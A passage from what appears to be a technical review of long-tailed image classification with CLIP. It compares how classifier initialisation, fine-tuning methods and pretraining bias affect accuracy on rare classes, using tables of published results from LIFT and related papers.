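| Random | 80.9 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 44.3 |
| Linear probing | 81.8 | 76.4 | 66.3 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 44.8 |
| Class means | 81.3 | 76.8 | 69.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| Text | 81.0 | 77.5 | 73.4 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 51.7 |

On the few-shot classes, initializing the classifier from the text encoder gives accuracy 9.0 points higher than random initialization on ImageNet-LT and 7.4 points higher on Places-LT. On the many-shot classes, the choice of starting classifier changes accuracy by less than a point on either dataset.

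One would expect this from the number of training examples. *LIFT+* makes five passes over these datasets, so a class with five images supplies 25 positive examples in the whole run, while a class with 1,280 images supplies 6,400. With that many examples, the larger class's weights can move a long way from a bad start. More training doesn't seem to make up for a bad start in the smaller class, since the 2024 LIFT paper made ten passes and got only 63.2% on ImageNet-LT from a random start.

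If the classifier starts from random weights, CLIP ends up slightly less accurate on the few-shot classes of both datasets than it was zero-shot. Much of the benefit of starting from the text encoder therefore comes from preserving the accuracy CLIP already had on these classes.

The effect is larger when the backbone is frozen and only the classifier is trained. In that setting, without test-time ensembling, *LIFT+* reports 41.2% accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT when the classifier starts from random weights. When it starts from text embeddings, accuracy in the 2024 paper is between 61.6% and 67.2%, depending on the learning rate.

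Class means also make a good starting classifier. They provide 5.0 of the 9.0 points on ImageNet-LT and 4.3 of the 7.4 on Places-LT, so even a noisy average of a dozen images gives over half of the benefit. Shi and colleagues suggest that text does better because it transfers the relations between classes, so similar classes start close together. That is plausible, but class means also place similar-looking classes close together, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the lower noise of the text vectors.

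### Splitting the Places-LT gap

The matched comparison on Places-LT gave CLIP a text start and ImageNet-21K a class-mean start, so its few-shot gap mixes two causes. *LIFT+* also reports CLIP with class means, which makes it possible to separate them. Let $A$ be accuracy for a given backbone and start. Then

$$A_{\text{CLIP, text}} - A_{\text{21K, means}} = \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{CLIP, text}} - A_{\text{CLIP, means}}\big)}_{\text{starting classifier}} + \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{CLIP, means}} - A_{\text{21K, means}}\big)}_{\text{backbone}} .$$

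The class-mean result for CLIP is available only with test-time ensembling, so all scores below use ensembling. The total few-shot gap is 4.4 points with ensembling and 5.3 without it.

| Places-LT | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text start | 52.1 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| CLIP, class means | 51.2 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-21K, class means | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 47.3 |
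| *Due to the starting classifier* | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| *Due to the backbone* | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Initializing the classifier from the text encoder accounts for about 70% of CLIP's lead over ImageNet-21K on the few-shot classes, while the backbone accounts for almost all of its lead on the many-shot classes. When both models use the same kind of classifier initialization, CLIP still does better in every group, but its lead is smallest on the rare classes. So on this dataset, the text initialization, not the image features, appears to be why CLIP's advantage grows toward the tail.

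In the 2024 paper, which used an earlier version of the code, Shi and colleagues report few-shot scores of 50.9%, 48.8% and 47.4% for the three rows. The same calculation attributes 2.1 points to starting the classifier from the text encoder and 1.4 to the backbone. The backbone again contributes more on the many-shot classes, at 2.7 points. The pattern is the same in both sets of results, but they come from the same group and similar code.

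These splits are calculated from published tables for one dataset, not measured in an experiment designed for the purpose. The standard error of a few-shot difference on this test set is about 0.8 points, so 3.1 points is a clear effect, but the true effect behind the 1.3-point difference could be close to zero or twice as large. The backbone's share also includes the effects of every difference between the two pretraining runs, including the images and the loss.

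Nobody can test the fourth combination, an ImageNet-21K backbone with a classifier that starts from text. The 3.1 points therefore show only how much the text start helps CLIP's features, which were trained to match text. Places-LT may also overstate that benefit, because its few-shot classes happen to suit zero-shot CLIP better than they suit OpenCLIP, whose text vectors might help less here.

Text-based initialisation and CLIP's earlier exposure to the rare classes are parts of the same explanation. The text encoder can place "lighthouse" correctly only because many captions in pretraining paired the word with pictures of lighthouses. Initialising the new classifier from the text encoder gives it knowledge from those pairs that a handful of training images would not provide.

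### When the name fails

If CLIP rarely saw a name in pretraining, its text vector may carry little information about the class. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that text-based initialisation may then amount to random initialisation. Species are the obvious example, because datasets often label them in Latin.

*Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares scientific and common English names in OpenCLIP prompts. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the ViT-L/14 model. The last column counts the scientific names that appear anywhere in the captions of LAION-400M, the model's training data.

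| Dataset | Scientific name | Scientific name and description | Common name | Scientific names in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-iNat (810 species of all kinds) | 9.2 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 468 of 810 |
| Semi-Aves (200 birds) | 11.1 | 12.5 | 59.0 | 173 of 200 |
| CUB-200 (200 birds) | 6.9 | 10.4 | 76.3 | 190 of 200 |
| Flowers102 (102 flowers) | 77.3 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 98 of 102 |

Replacing scientific names with common ones, such as "Ciconia nigra" with "black stork", raises CLIP's accuracy on birds from around 10% to between 59% and 76%. The change teaches the model nothing new about the birds, so the image encoder could evidently already distinguish many of them. The 59.0% result is on Semi-Aves, whose birds come from iNaturalist 2018, and it beats the 56.6% of a supervised model pretrained on ImageNet.

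How often a name occurs in the training data probably matters more than whether it occurs at all. Parashar and colleagues attribute the failures to missing scientific names, but their counts support this only in part. LAION-400M contains 95% of the scientific names in CUB-200 and 96% of the flower names, yet the model's accuracy is under 7% on CUB-200 and 77% on flowers. Choosing whichever name is more frequent in the captions gives 79.0% on flowers, better than either kind of name alone.

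Common names don't help with every kind of species. With the smaller ViT-B/32 model on Semi-iNat, they raise accuracy from 20.0% to 61.4% on mammals and from 6.1% to 37.6% on birds. But accuracy on insects reaches only 9.8%, and accuracy on plants falls from 10.8% to 9.4%. Average accuracy only doubles because insects and plants make up 600 of the 810 species.

*Species196* (2023) also finds that common names work best for OpenCLIP, and that descriptions written by a language model work better than scientific names in most of the models it tests. For CLIP-style models trained on biodiversity data, *CrypticBio* (2025) gets the best overall results from prompts that combine the scientific and common names, such as "Bellis perennis commonly known as Common daisy". *IchthyoNoma* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi fish, notes that a species may also have local names and outdated scientific synonyms.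 Each name would give a classifier a different starting point.

Another option is to replace the class name with visual words that describe the class. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) selects these words using a few images of each class. On iNaturalist, this raises zero-shot CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 7.25%, using a general pool of about 600 attributes that mostly describe people. A list made for plants and insects would presumably do better. But choosing words from a few images brings back some of the sampling noise that using the name avoids.

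These results are all zero-shot, and none of the studies fine-tunes a long-tailed classifier from the improved names. But they suggest a reason for CLIP's small deficit on iNaturalist 2018. If its text vectors carry little information about most species, CLIP started from a poor classifier there, while ImageNet-21K started from class means. On the other two datasets, class means beat a random start by more than four points on the few-shot classes, which is larger than CLIP's 1.6-point few-shot deficit on iNaturalist. Running CLIP with class means, or with common names where they exist, would show whether the starting classifier explains the deficit, but neither LIFT paper reports this.

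If the prompt is only the class name, classes that share a name also start with the same weights. Only the training images can then separate ImageNet's two crane classes, the bird and the machine, which is easy with a thousand images of each and much harder with five.

### What better prompts add

For everyday classes, the exact wording of the prompt matters little once training begins. Shi and colleagues tried several prompts on ImageNet-LT, with test-time ensembling. Few-shot accuracy was 72.3% with the class name alone, 73.4% with "a photo of a" before the name, and 73.3% with an average over many templates.

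Starting the classifier from descriptions that leave out the class name gives 68.2%. This is five points better than a random start, so CLIP can place a class partly from a written description of its appearance. It is slightly worse than the 69.4% from class means, which need no text. Most of the benefit of starting from text seems to come from the class name.

### Using text throughout fine-tuning

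LIFT discards the text encoder's output as a separate signal once training starts. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* proposes a method called Sage that keeps using it, on the grounds that tuning the image encoder with visual features alone weakens its match with the text. Sage reaches the following accuracies with CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Benchmark | All | Many | Medium | Few |
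|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | 78.8 | 82.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| Places-LT | 52.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 80.9 | 74.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

The method makes four changes to LIFT. It feeds text information into an adapter in every transformer block, averages the starting text vectors over 60 prompt templates, changes the loss, and combines the scores of the original and fine-tuned models. The next table shows few-shot accuracy as these changes are added one at a time. The first row matches LIFT's published scores with test-time ensembling.

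| Few-shot accuracy | CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 76.7 | 73.4 | 50.9 | 82.2 |
| + text-guided adapter | 76.8 | 72.8 | 51.7 | 82.4 |
| + averaged prompts | 77.2 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 82.5 |
| + changed loss | 78.3 | 74.0 | 53.2 | 83.0 |
| + combined scores | 80.0 | 74.8 | 53.8 | 83.1 |

The text-guided adapter, which gives the method its name, does little for rare classes. It raises accuracy by 0.8 points on Places-LT and lowers it by 0.6 points on ImageNet-LT. This may be because every image gets the same text vector, the average of the classifier weights over all classes. That vector can describe the dataset as a whole but can't single out a rare class.

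The changed loss adds more, between 0.5 and 1.1 points, but it has nothing to do with text. It multiplies the class size $n_k$ in the logit-adjusted loss by a factor proportional to $n_k^{\gamma}$. The constants cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log\frac{n_y^{\,1+\gamma}\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k^{\,1+\gamma}\,e^{z_k}} .$$

This is ordinary logit adjustment made slightly stronger, by 5% on three of these benchmarks and 8.5% on iNaturalist.

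The final step does use the original text vectors. If $f$ and $w_k$ are the fine-tuned image feature and class weights, and $f^{0}$ and $w_k^{0}$ are CLIP's originals, the score becomes

$$\hat{z}_k = w_k\cdot f + s_1\, w_k\cdot f^{0} + s_2\, w_k^{0}\cdot f ,$$

where training sets $s_1$ and $s_2$. This adds 1.7 points on CIFAR-100-LT, under one point on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, and almost nothing on iNaturalist, where the names are least informative. The ablation doesn't separate the term with the original text vectors from the one with the original image features, so some of even this gain may come from the images.

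## The case that the fine-tuning method decides

Sage gains some accuracy on rare classes by mixing CLIP's original features back in after training. Shi and colleagues argue that those features must also be preserved during training. They claim that updating every backbone weight hurts accuracy on rare classes, and that CLIP keeps its advantage there only if fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged.

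### Full against lightweight fine-tuning

The 2024 LIFT paper compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16. All the trained versions use the logit-adjusted loss and text-based initialisation, and all scores include test-time ensembling. For full fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues chose the best of six learning rates.

| Method | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | Places-LT: Many | Medium | Few |
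|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| Classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Arbitrary small share of weights | 80.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| LIFT (adapters) | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 50.9 |

Full fine-tuning has the best many-shot score on ImageNet-LT, but it is only 0.9 points ahead of LIFT. On few-shot classes, it is 19.6 points behind LIFT and 13.9 points behind CLIP without fine-tuning. The pattern on Places-LT is similar, except that full fine-tuning has no gain on many-shot classes.

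LIFT's adapters run alongside the existing layers, whose weights don't change. On ImageNet-LT, the adapter in each transformer block compresses 768 numbers to 32, expands them back to 768, multiplies the result by a learned scale, and adds it to the block's output. Training an arbitrary selection of the existing weights instead works almost as well, so the adapter's design doesn't matter much.

In these experiments, full fine-tuning removes CLIP's advantage on two datasets and most of it on the third. Without ensembling, fully fine-tuned CLIP gets 35.3% on the few-shot classes of Places-LT. That equals PaCo's score with an ImageNet-1K ResNet-152 and is 11 points below the lightly tuned ImageNet-21K backbone. On the few-shot species of iNaturalist 2018, it gets 72.7%, slightly less than LiVT, which had no outside pretraining. On ImageNet-LT, it still leads LiVT, but by 11 points instead of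 30.

However, these are one group's results for a method that is hard to tune. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues got 63.9% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT with full fine-tuning, so by their result the gap to LIFT would be about 8 points instead of 20.

### Why changing every weight could hurt

A backbone with 86 million adjustable weights can learn to give five training images of a class nearly identical features. It may do this partly by using details the five images happen to share, such as a background. A new image of the class lacks these details, so its features are further from the class centre. A thousand training images have fewer accidental similarities and cover more of the variation in the test images.

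Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in two sets of cosine similarities. Similarities between the average features of different classes measure how well the model separates the classes, and similarities between individual images and their own class average measure how tightly each class clusters. After full fine-tuning, the averages of different classes were almost at right angles, which is good for classification, but the training images of rare classes clustered much more tightly than their test images did. Lightweight fine-tuning separated the classes about as well, and the training and test images of rare classes had nearly the same spread.

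This matters for logit adjustment, which assumes that the training and test images of a class have the same distribution. Let $P_s$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $P_t$ for those in the balanced test data. For an image with features $\phi$, the assumption fails to the extent that this ratio differs from 1:

$$\zeta_k(\phi) = \frac{P_s(\phi \mid y=k)}{P_t(\phi \mid y=k)}.$$

If $\pi_k$ is again the share of class $k$ in the training set, Bayes' rule puts the ratio into the loss:

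$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(z_y + \log\pi_y + \log\zeta_y)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + \log\pi_k + \log\zeta_k)} .$$

The ordinary logit-adjusted loss leaves out $\log\zeta_k$, so a model that fits this loss perfectly learns a score that is off by that amount. Suppose the features of a rare-class test image are one-tenth as likely under the class's training distribution as under its test distribution. Then the ratio $\zeta$ is 0.1, and the score for the correct class is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ too low. If the ratio is 1 for a competing frequent class, the model may well predict that class instead.

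Shi and colleagues state as a proposition that underestimating the probability of such features within a class leads to an underestimated loss on that class and biases predictions toward other classes. The algebra behind the ratio is sound, but it only shows what happens if the two distributions differ, not whether updating more weights makes them differ or by how much. Shi and colleagues use the clustering of the features as evidence that it does, because they can't observe the distributions directly.

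The 2024 paper also defines the ratio for images rather than features. Fine-tuning can't change the distribution of images, so it can't change that ratio. *LIFT+* replaces the image with its features, which makes more sense. But if the features fit the training images better than new images of the same class, the model has overfit. The proposition therefore explains how overfitting can make logit adjustment fail, but doesn't establish that full fine-tuning has to overfit.

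### Do the rare classes overfit?

The 2024 paper also compares accuracy on training and test images. The table gives the few-shot results without ensembling.

| Method | ImageNet-LT: Train | Test | Gap | Places-LT: Train | Test | Gap | iNaturalist: Train | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, best learning rate | 72.8 | 52.1 | 20.7 | 66.8 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 24.1 |
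| Full fine-tuning, LIFT's learning rate | 86.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 30.5 | 51.5 | 98.7 | 71.8 | 26.9 |
| Classifier only, best learning rate | 91.7 | 67.2 | 24.5 | 79.1 | 46.8 | 32.3 | 85.4 | 62.1 | 23.3 |
| LIFT | 88.9 | 71.5 | 17.4 | 71.1 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 18.3 |

LIFT has the smallest gap on all three datasets. When full fine-tuning uses LIFT's learning rate, the gap reaches 43 points on ImageNet-LT and 52 on Places-LT, which is severe overfitting.

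The evidence is weaker at the best learning rate. On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, training only the classifier gives a larger gap than full fine-tuning, but test accuracy is also higher, by 15 and 11.5 points respectively. Classifier-only training freezes the backbone, so its features can't have contracted around the training images, and a large gap can evidently come from the classifier alone.

On ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning at its best learning rate also gets 27% of the rare *training* images wrong. It trails LIFT by 16 points on the training images and 19 on the test images, so overfitting doesn't explain most of the deficit. The model seems not to have learned the rare classes well, perhaps because the learning rate that was best overall was too low for them. Overfitting is a better explanation for Places-LT, where full fine-tuning is only 4 points behind LIFT on the training images but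 15 behind on the test images.

### CLIP features alone do not protect the tail

Freezing the backbone isn't enough either. Shi and colleagues built LIFT in steps, starting with a frozen backbone and a new classifier trained with plain cross-entropy. Only the last row of the table includes ensembling.

| Step | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | Places-LT: Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, cross-entropy | 82.6 | 56.7 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
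| + adapters | 84.7 | 66.3 | 33.7 | 16.4 |
| + logit-adjusted loss | 79.7 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 40.5 |
| + text-based initialisation | 80.2 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| + test-time ensembling | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 50.9 |

The model in the first row keeps all of CLIP's original image features, but training on imbalanced data has made its new classifier seldom predict rare classes. The loss makes the largest difference, at 28 points, followed by the adapters at 20.

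The order of the steps could have inflated one of these contributions. *LIFT+* provides a check with an ablation that starts with the logit-adjusted loss and then adds the adapters, which raises few-shot accuracy from 41.2% to 61.6%. The adapters therefore add about 20 points with either loss. They add much less once the classifier is initialised from text. LIFT then beats the best frozen backbone by only 4.3 points, so adapters and text-based initialisation partly solve the same problem.

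None of these steps updates the whole backbone. The ablation is good evidence for changing the backbone a little instead of not at all, but it does not measure the harm from changing all of it.

### What earlier CLIP methods found

Researchers had noticed the trade-off between frequent and rare classes before LIFT. In 2021, *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model* reported ImageNet-LT results for updating CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder, or both, using a ResNet-50.

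| Encoders updated | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (zero-shot) | 59.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| Image only | 70.4 | 65.4 | 58.0 |
| Text only | 70.6 | 65.4 | 55.9 |
| Both | 71.3 | 65.4 | 54.1 |

These runs probably used balanced sampling, since the same paper reports only 41.0% accuracy on few-shot classes when both encoders are updated without it. Updating both raises many-shot accuracy by 12 points and lowers few-shot accuracy by 3.5. But updating the whole image encoder alone doesn't lower few-shot accuracy, which is evidence against the view that heavy fine-tuning of the image encoder causes the harm to rare classes. The text encoder, which supplies the classifier, stayed fixed in that run, and this may have kept the image features from drifting.

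BALLAD, the method that came out of these experiments, has two stages. It first updates both encoders for 50 passes over the long-tailed data, with CLIP's contrastive loss and no balancing. Then it freezes them and trains one small layer for 10 passes, drawing every class equally often. If $f$ is the image feature from the first stage, the second stage changes it to

$$f^{*} = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}f + b) + (1-\lambda)\,f, \qquad \lambda = 0.2,$$

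so most of the original feature remains.

With the ResNet-50, balancing the second stage raises few-shot accuracy from 39.0% to 59.5%. The encoder is the same with and without balancing, so full fine-tuning can't have erased what distinguishes the rare classes. Most of the apparent damage was in how the model used its features. With ViT-B/16, BALLAD's two-stage full fine-tuning updates all 150 million of CLIP's weights and reaches 69.8% on these classes. LIFT, a light fine-tuning method that takes much less compute, scores only 1.7 points higher without ensembling.

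Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) were less successful on rare classes in *VL-LTR*. They collected sentences about each class, mainly from Wikipedia, and trained both of CLIP's encoders to match images with sentences about their class. A second loss term kept the image-sentence similarities close to the original CLIP's. They then froze the text encoder and trained the image encoder further, together with a classifier that weighs the most useful sentences for each image.

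With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, VL-LTR gets 77.8% on the many-shot classes, 17 points above zero-shot CLIP. On the few-shot classes it gets 50.8%, almost 8 points below zero-shot CLIP's 58.6%, while plain fine-tuning of the same model gets only 34.5%. The few-shot order is the same on Places-LT, where zero-shot CLIP gets 40.1%, VL-LTR 38.4% and plain fine-tuning 22.7%.

VL-LTR's lower few-shot accuracy is more likely due to its sampling than to heavy fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues sampled classes in proportion to the square root of their size, which only reduces the imbalance ratio of ImageNet-LT from 256 to 16. When BALLAD's second stage used square-root sampling instead of equal sampling, its few-shot accuracy fell from 59.5% to 50.9%, almost exactly VL-LTR's score. However, the term that kept VL-LTR close to CLIP did help, since overall accuracy dropped from 70.1% to 66.2% without it.

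### Freezing CLIP and adding a decoder

New layers can also be added after CLIP's image encoder, with the encoder itself left unchanged. In *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Imbalanced Learning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) added three transformer blocks, which they call a decoder, and a classifier, without using the text encoder. The first three rows below use plain cross-entropy, and the last uses balanced softmax, another name for the logit-adjusted loss. The backbone is ViT-L/14.

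| Method | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | iNaturalist: Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 87.3 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 62.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.0 | 65.0 | 39.9 | 79.4 | 67.6 | 59.1 |
| Decoder | 87.2 | 72.7 | 49.1 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Decoder, balanced softmax | 83.6 | 77.8 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning is twice as accurate on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT as a classifier trained on frozen features, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found. The two groups used different losses and initialised their classifiers differently. Without logit adjustment or initialising it from text embeddings, a new classifier on frozen features does so badly on rare classes that full fine-tuning looks good by comparison. Wang and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two methods,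 so the size of the difference isn't reliable.

The decoder does better than full fine-tuning on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, which supports leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. But its ViT-B/16 version adds 21 million weights and reaches 73.2% overall on ImageNet-LT, while LIFT reaches 77.0% by training 0.62 million parameters inside the backbone. On iNaturalist, the decoder reaches 59.2% and LIFT reaches 79.1%. Part of that gap comes from training time, since the decoder made about five passes over the data and LIFT made twenty. With five passes, LIFT reaches 67.3%, which is still 8 points ahead. Small changes inside the backbone seem to work better than a large module trained from scratch after it, though LIFT also starts with a better classifier.

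The decoder's advantage over full fine-tuning mostly disappears with a CLIP ResNet-101. When both use balanced softmax, full fine-tuning scores 43.6% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT and the decoder scores 40.5%. On the few-shot species of iNaturalist, the scores are 46.4% and 21.5%. The decoder does better on rare classes only on Places-LT, by about two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that transformer blocks don't suit ResNet features.

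### When the backbone has to change

iNaturalist is the clearest case where leaving CLIP's weights alone does harm. In the LIFT experiments, a classifier on the frozen backbone gets 57.9% overall and full fine-tuning gets 72.7%. Full fine-tuning is also 10.6 points better on the few-shot species, the group it is supposed to hurt. CLIP's features evidently need considerable adjustment before they can separate thousands of similar species, and the dataset is large enough to support it.

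Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that how much the backbone should change depends on the dataset. When they trained only the last few of its twelve transformer blocks, the best number to train was two on ImageNet-LT, one on Places-LT and six on iNaturalist. LIFT beats full fine-tuning on iNaturalist too, with 79.1% overall accuracy, but its adapters there are much larger than on the other datasets. They have 4.75 million weights, over 5% of the size of the backbone.

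The size of the updates matters as well as how many weights change. When Shi and colleagues raised the learning rate of full fine-tuning from its best value to the one LIFT uses, overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 72.9% to 61.7%. BALLAD updates CLIP's encoders at a rate of 0.00001, fifty times lower than the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005. The two losses differ in scale, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but smaller updates may be one reason why BALLAD's full fine-tuning did less damage.

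Lightweight fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on rare classes. Adding learned input vectors only at the first layer, one of the lightest methods in the comparison, gives 66.8% accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, slightly less than zero-shot CLIP. Training LIFT for 30 passes instead of 10 lowers its few-shot accuracy from 71.5% to 69.4% and raises its many-shot accuracy by about a percentage point.

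LIFT is even more sensitive to the number by which it multiplies cosine similarities to get class scores. Lowering this number from 25 to 15 reduces its accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT from 73.4% to 55.9% with ensembling, which removes almost all of its advantage over full fine-tuning. A small multiplier limits how far apart two scores can be. On ImageNet-LT, the logit-adjusted loss requires a margin of up to $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ to offset the difference in class size, so the model may be unable to raise the rare classes' scores enough.

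### Does full fine-tuning hurt ImageNet-21K as much?

If full fine-tuning damages every pretrained backbone equally, the choice of fine-tuning method affects accuracy on rare classes but doesn't explain why CLIP beats ImageNet-21K. The LIFT papers don't show whether the damage is equal, because they fine-tune the ImageNet-21K backbone only lightly. The closest substitute for a fully fine-tuned version is the retrieval method RAC, which updates all the weights of its ImageNet-21K backbone. The table compares few-shot accuracy without ensembling, using the 2024 results for CLIP and the *LIFT+* results for lightly tuned ImageNet-21K.

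| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Places-LT: Few | iNaturalist: Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Light (LIFT) | 50.5 | 81.1 |
| CLIP | Full | 35.3 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | Light (LIFT+) | 46.3 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | Full, with retrieval (RAC) | 41.8 | 81.1 |

CLIP loses 15.2 points on Places-LT and 8.4 on iNaturalist when all its weights are fine-tuned. The corresponding differences for ImageNet-21K are 4.5 and 1.3 points. If these figures are representative, full fine-tuning harms CLIP more and would put it behind ImageNet-21K on the rare Places classes, where it now leads. But retrieval may have hidden some of the damage in RAC, and the training procedures differ in other ways. The missing experiment would fully fine-tune both backbones with the same loss, the same kind of starting classifier, and a separate learning-rate search for each.

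### Errors that light fine-tuning still causes

Recent work suggests that light fine-tuning also erases some of what CLIP learned in pretraining. *CUE* (2026) examined LIFT on CIFAR-100-LT and found that the fine-tuned model misclassified many test images that zero-shot CLIP had classified correctly, especially in rare classes. In most of these new errors, the model chose a related class. The paper attributes this to training labels that give each image a single correct class. Training therefore treats related classes as simply wrong, and the model comes to favor frequent classes over related rare ones.

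As a remedy, CUE gives each training image extra labels: the five incorrect classes that zero-shot CLIP rates as most similar to the image, and classes that a language model lists as related to the correct one. The model still learns the correct class through the logit-adjusted loss, while two additional loss terms train it to recognise the extra classes too. CUE trains the same number of backbone weights as LIFT, about 0.1 million. The scores below are for CLIP ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100-LT.

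| Method | Imbalance ratio | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT (rerun for the CUE paper) | 100 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 81.3 | 74.3 |
| CUE | 100 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| LIFT (rerun for the CUE paper) | 50 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| CUE | 50 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 83.9 |

At a ratio of 100, few-shot accuracy rises by 7.7 points while the model trains the same number of weights. That result is almost five points above the 77.1% that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues got with a similar lightweight method. The method's extra labels help the model keep relations between classes that CLIP learned in pretraining. But some of those labels are zero-shot CLIP's guesses, so they could reinforce mistakes where CLIP already confuses two classes.

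## The bias CLIP brings from its own pretraining data

Fine-tuning that preserves CLIP's pretrained knowledge also preserves its weaknesses. CLIP's web data is itself long-tailed, and Chen and colleagues, who compared the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, argue that this imbalance now limits accuracy more than the imbalance in the downstream training set. They call the effect parameter imbalance, because researchers usually can't inspect the pretraining data and see its influence only through the model's weights. A plainer name is pretraining bias, a model's preference for classes that were frequent in its pretraining data.

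### Estimating the hidden class frequencies

Chen and colleagues infer the pretraining class frequencies from the model's behaviour. The method comes from Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*. It runs logit adjustment in reverse, by searching for the class frequencies whose correction gives the best predictions on a balanced set of labelled images. With $z_k(x)$ as the zero-shot score, the estimate is the set of class shares $q$ that minimises the cross-entropy of the corrected scores:

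$$\hat q = \arg\min_{q}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\big(z_{y_i}(x_i)-\log q_{y_i}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(z_k(x_i)-\log q_k\big)}, \qquad q_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k q_k = 1 .$$

At the minimum, the corrected model gives each class an average probability equal to its share of the labelled images. So a class gets a low estimated frequency when zero-shot CLIP predicts it too rarely. The calculation uses no pretraining images.

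Zhu and colleagues also offer a shortcut that works better with few labelled images. Let $P_{ij}$ be the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to class $i$ on images of class $j$. The estimated class frequencies must then satisfy $q_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,q_j$. Suppose CLIP gives photos of wolves a probability of 0.8 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "coyote", and photos of coyotes 0.4 for "wolf" and 0.6 for "coyote". If $q$ is the frequency of wolves, solving $q = 0.8q + 0.4(1-q)$ gives $q = 2/3$, twice the frequency of coyotes. If CLIP confused the two equally often in both directions, their estimated frequencies would be equal, however hard they were to tell apart.

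Chen and colleagues estimate that, among the Places-LT classes, the most frequent was 57.5 times as common as the least frequent in CLIP's pretraining data, 63.3 times in OpenCLIP's and 60.2 times in MetaCLIP's. The ratio in the Places-LT training set is 996.

### Nine groups of classes

Chen and colleagues divided the classes into three groups by estimated pretraining frequency and crossed these with the usual many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot groups. (They describe the pretraining groups as 30%, 30% and 40% of the classes, but their averages fit equal thirds.) They lightly fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on Places-LT and measured accuracy in each of the nine combinations. Accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both the pretraining data and Places-LT.

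Replacing plain cross-entropy with the logit-adjusted loss corrected most of the downstream imbalance. But accuracy was still much lower for classes with low estimated pretraining frequency than for those with high frequency, and the change also lowered accuracy on many-shot classes that were rare in pretraining. Chen and colleagues conclude that logit adjustment helps the downstream tail at the expense of these classes. They may be right, but logit adjustment usually lowers accuracy on many-shot classes whatever their pretraining frequency, so it matters whether the ones rare in pretraining lose more than the rest.

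*Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) presents nearly the opposite view, that zero-shot CLIP is balanced and fine-tuning causes the imbalance. Its setting is one where many devices train a shared model on their own data. The two views are compatible if "balanced" refers to different groups. On ImageNet-LT, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is about equal across the downstream groups but still varies enormously between individual classes.

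### Correcting for both tails

Generalized logit adjustment adds the scores of the fine-tuned model and the zero-shot model, and subtracts the logarithm of the class frequency that each was trained on:

$$f_{\text{GLA}}(x)_k = f_{\text{ft}}(x)_k + f_{\text{zs}}(x)_k - \log \pi_k - \log \hat q_k .$$

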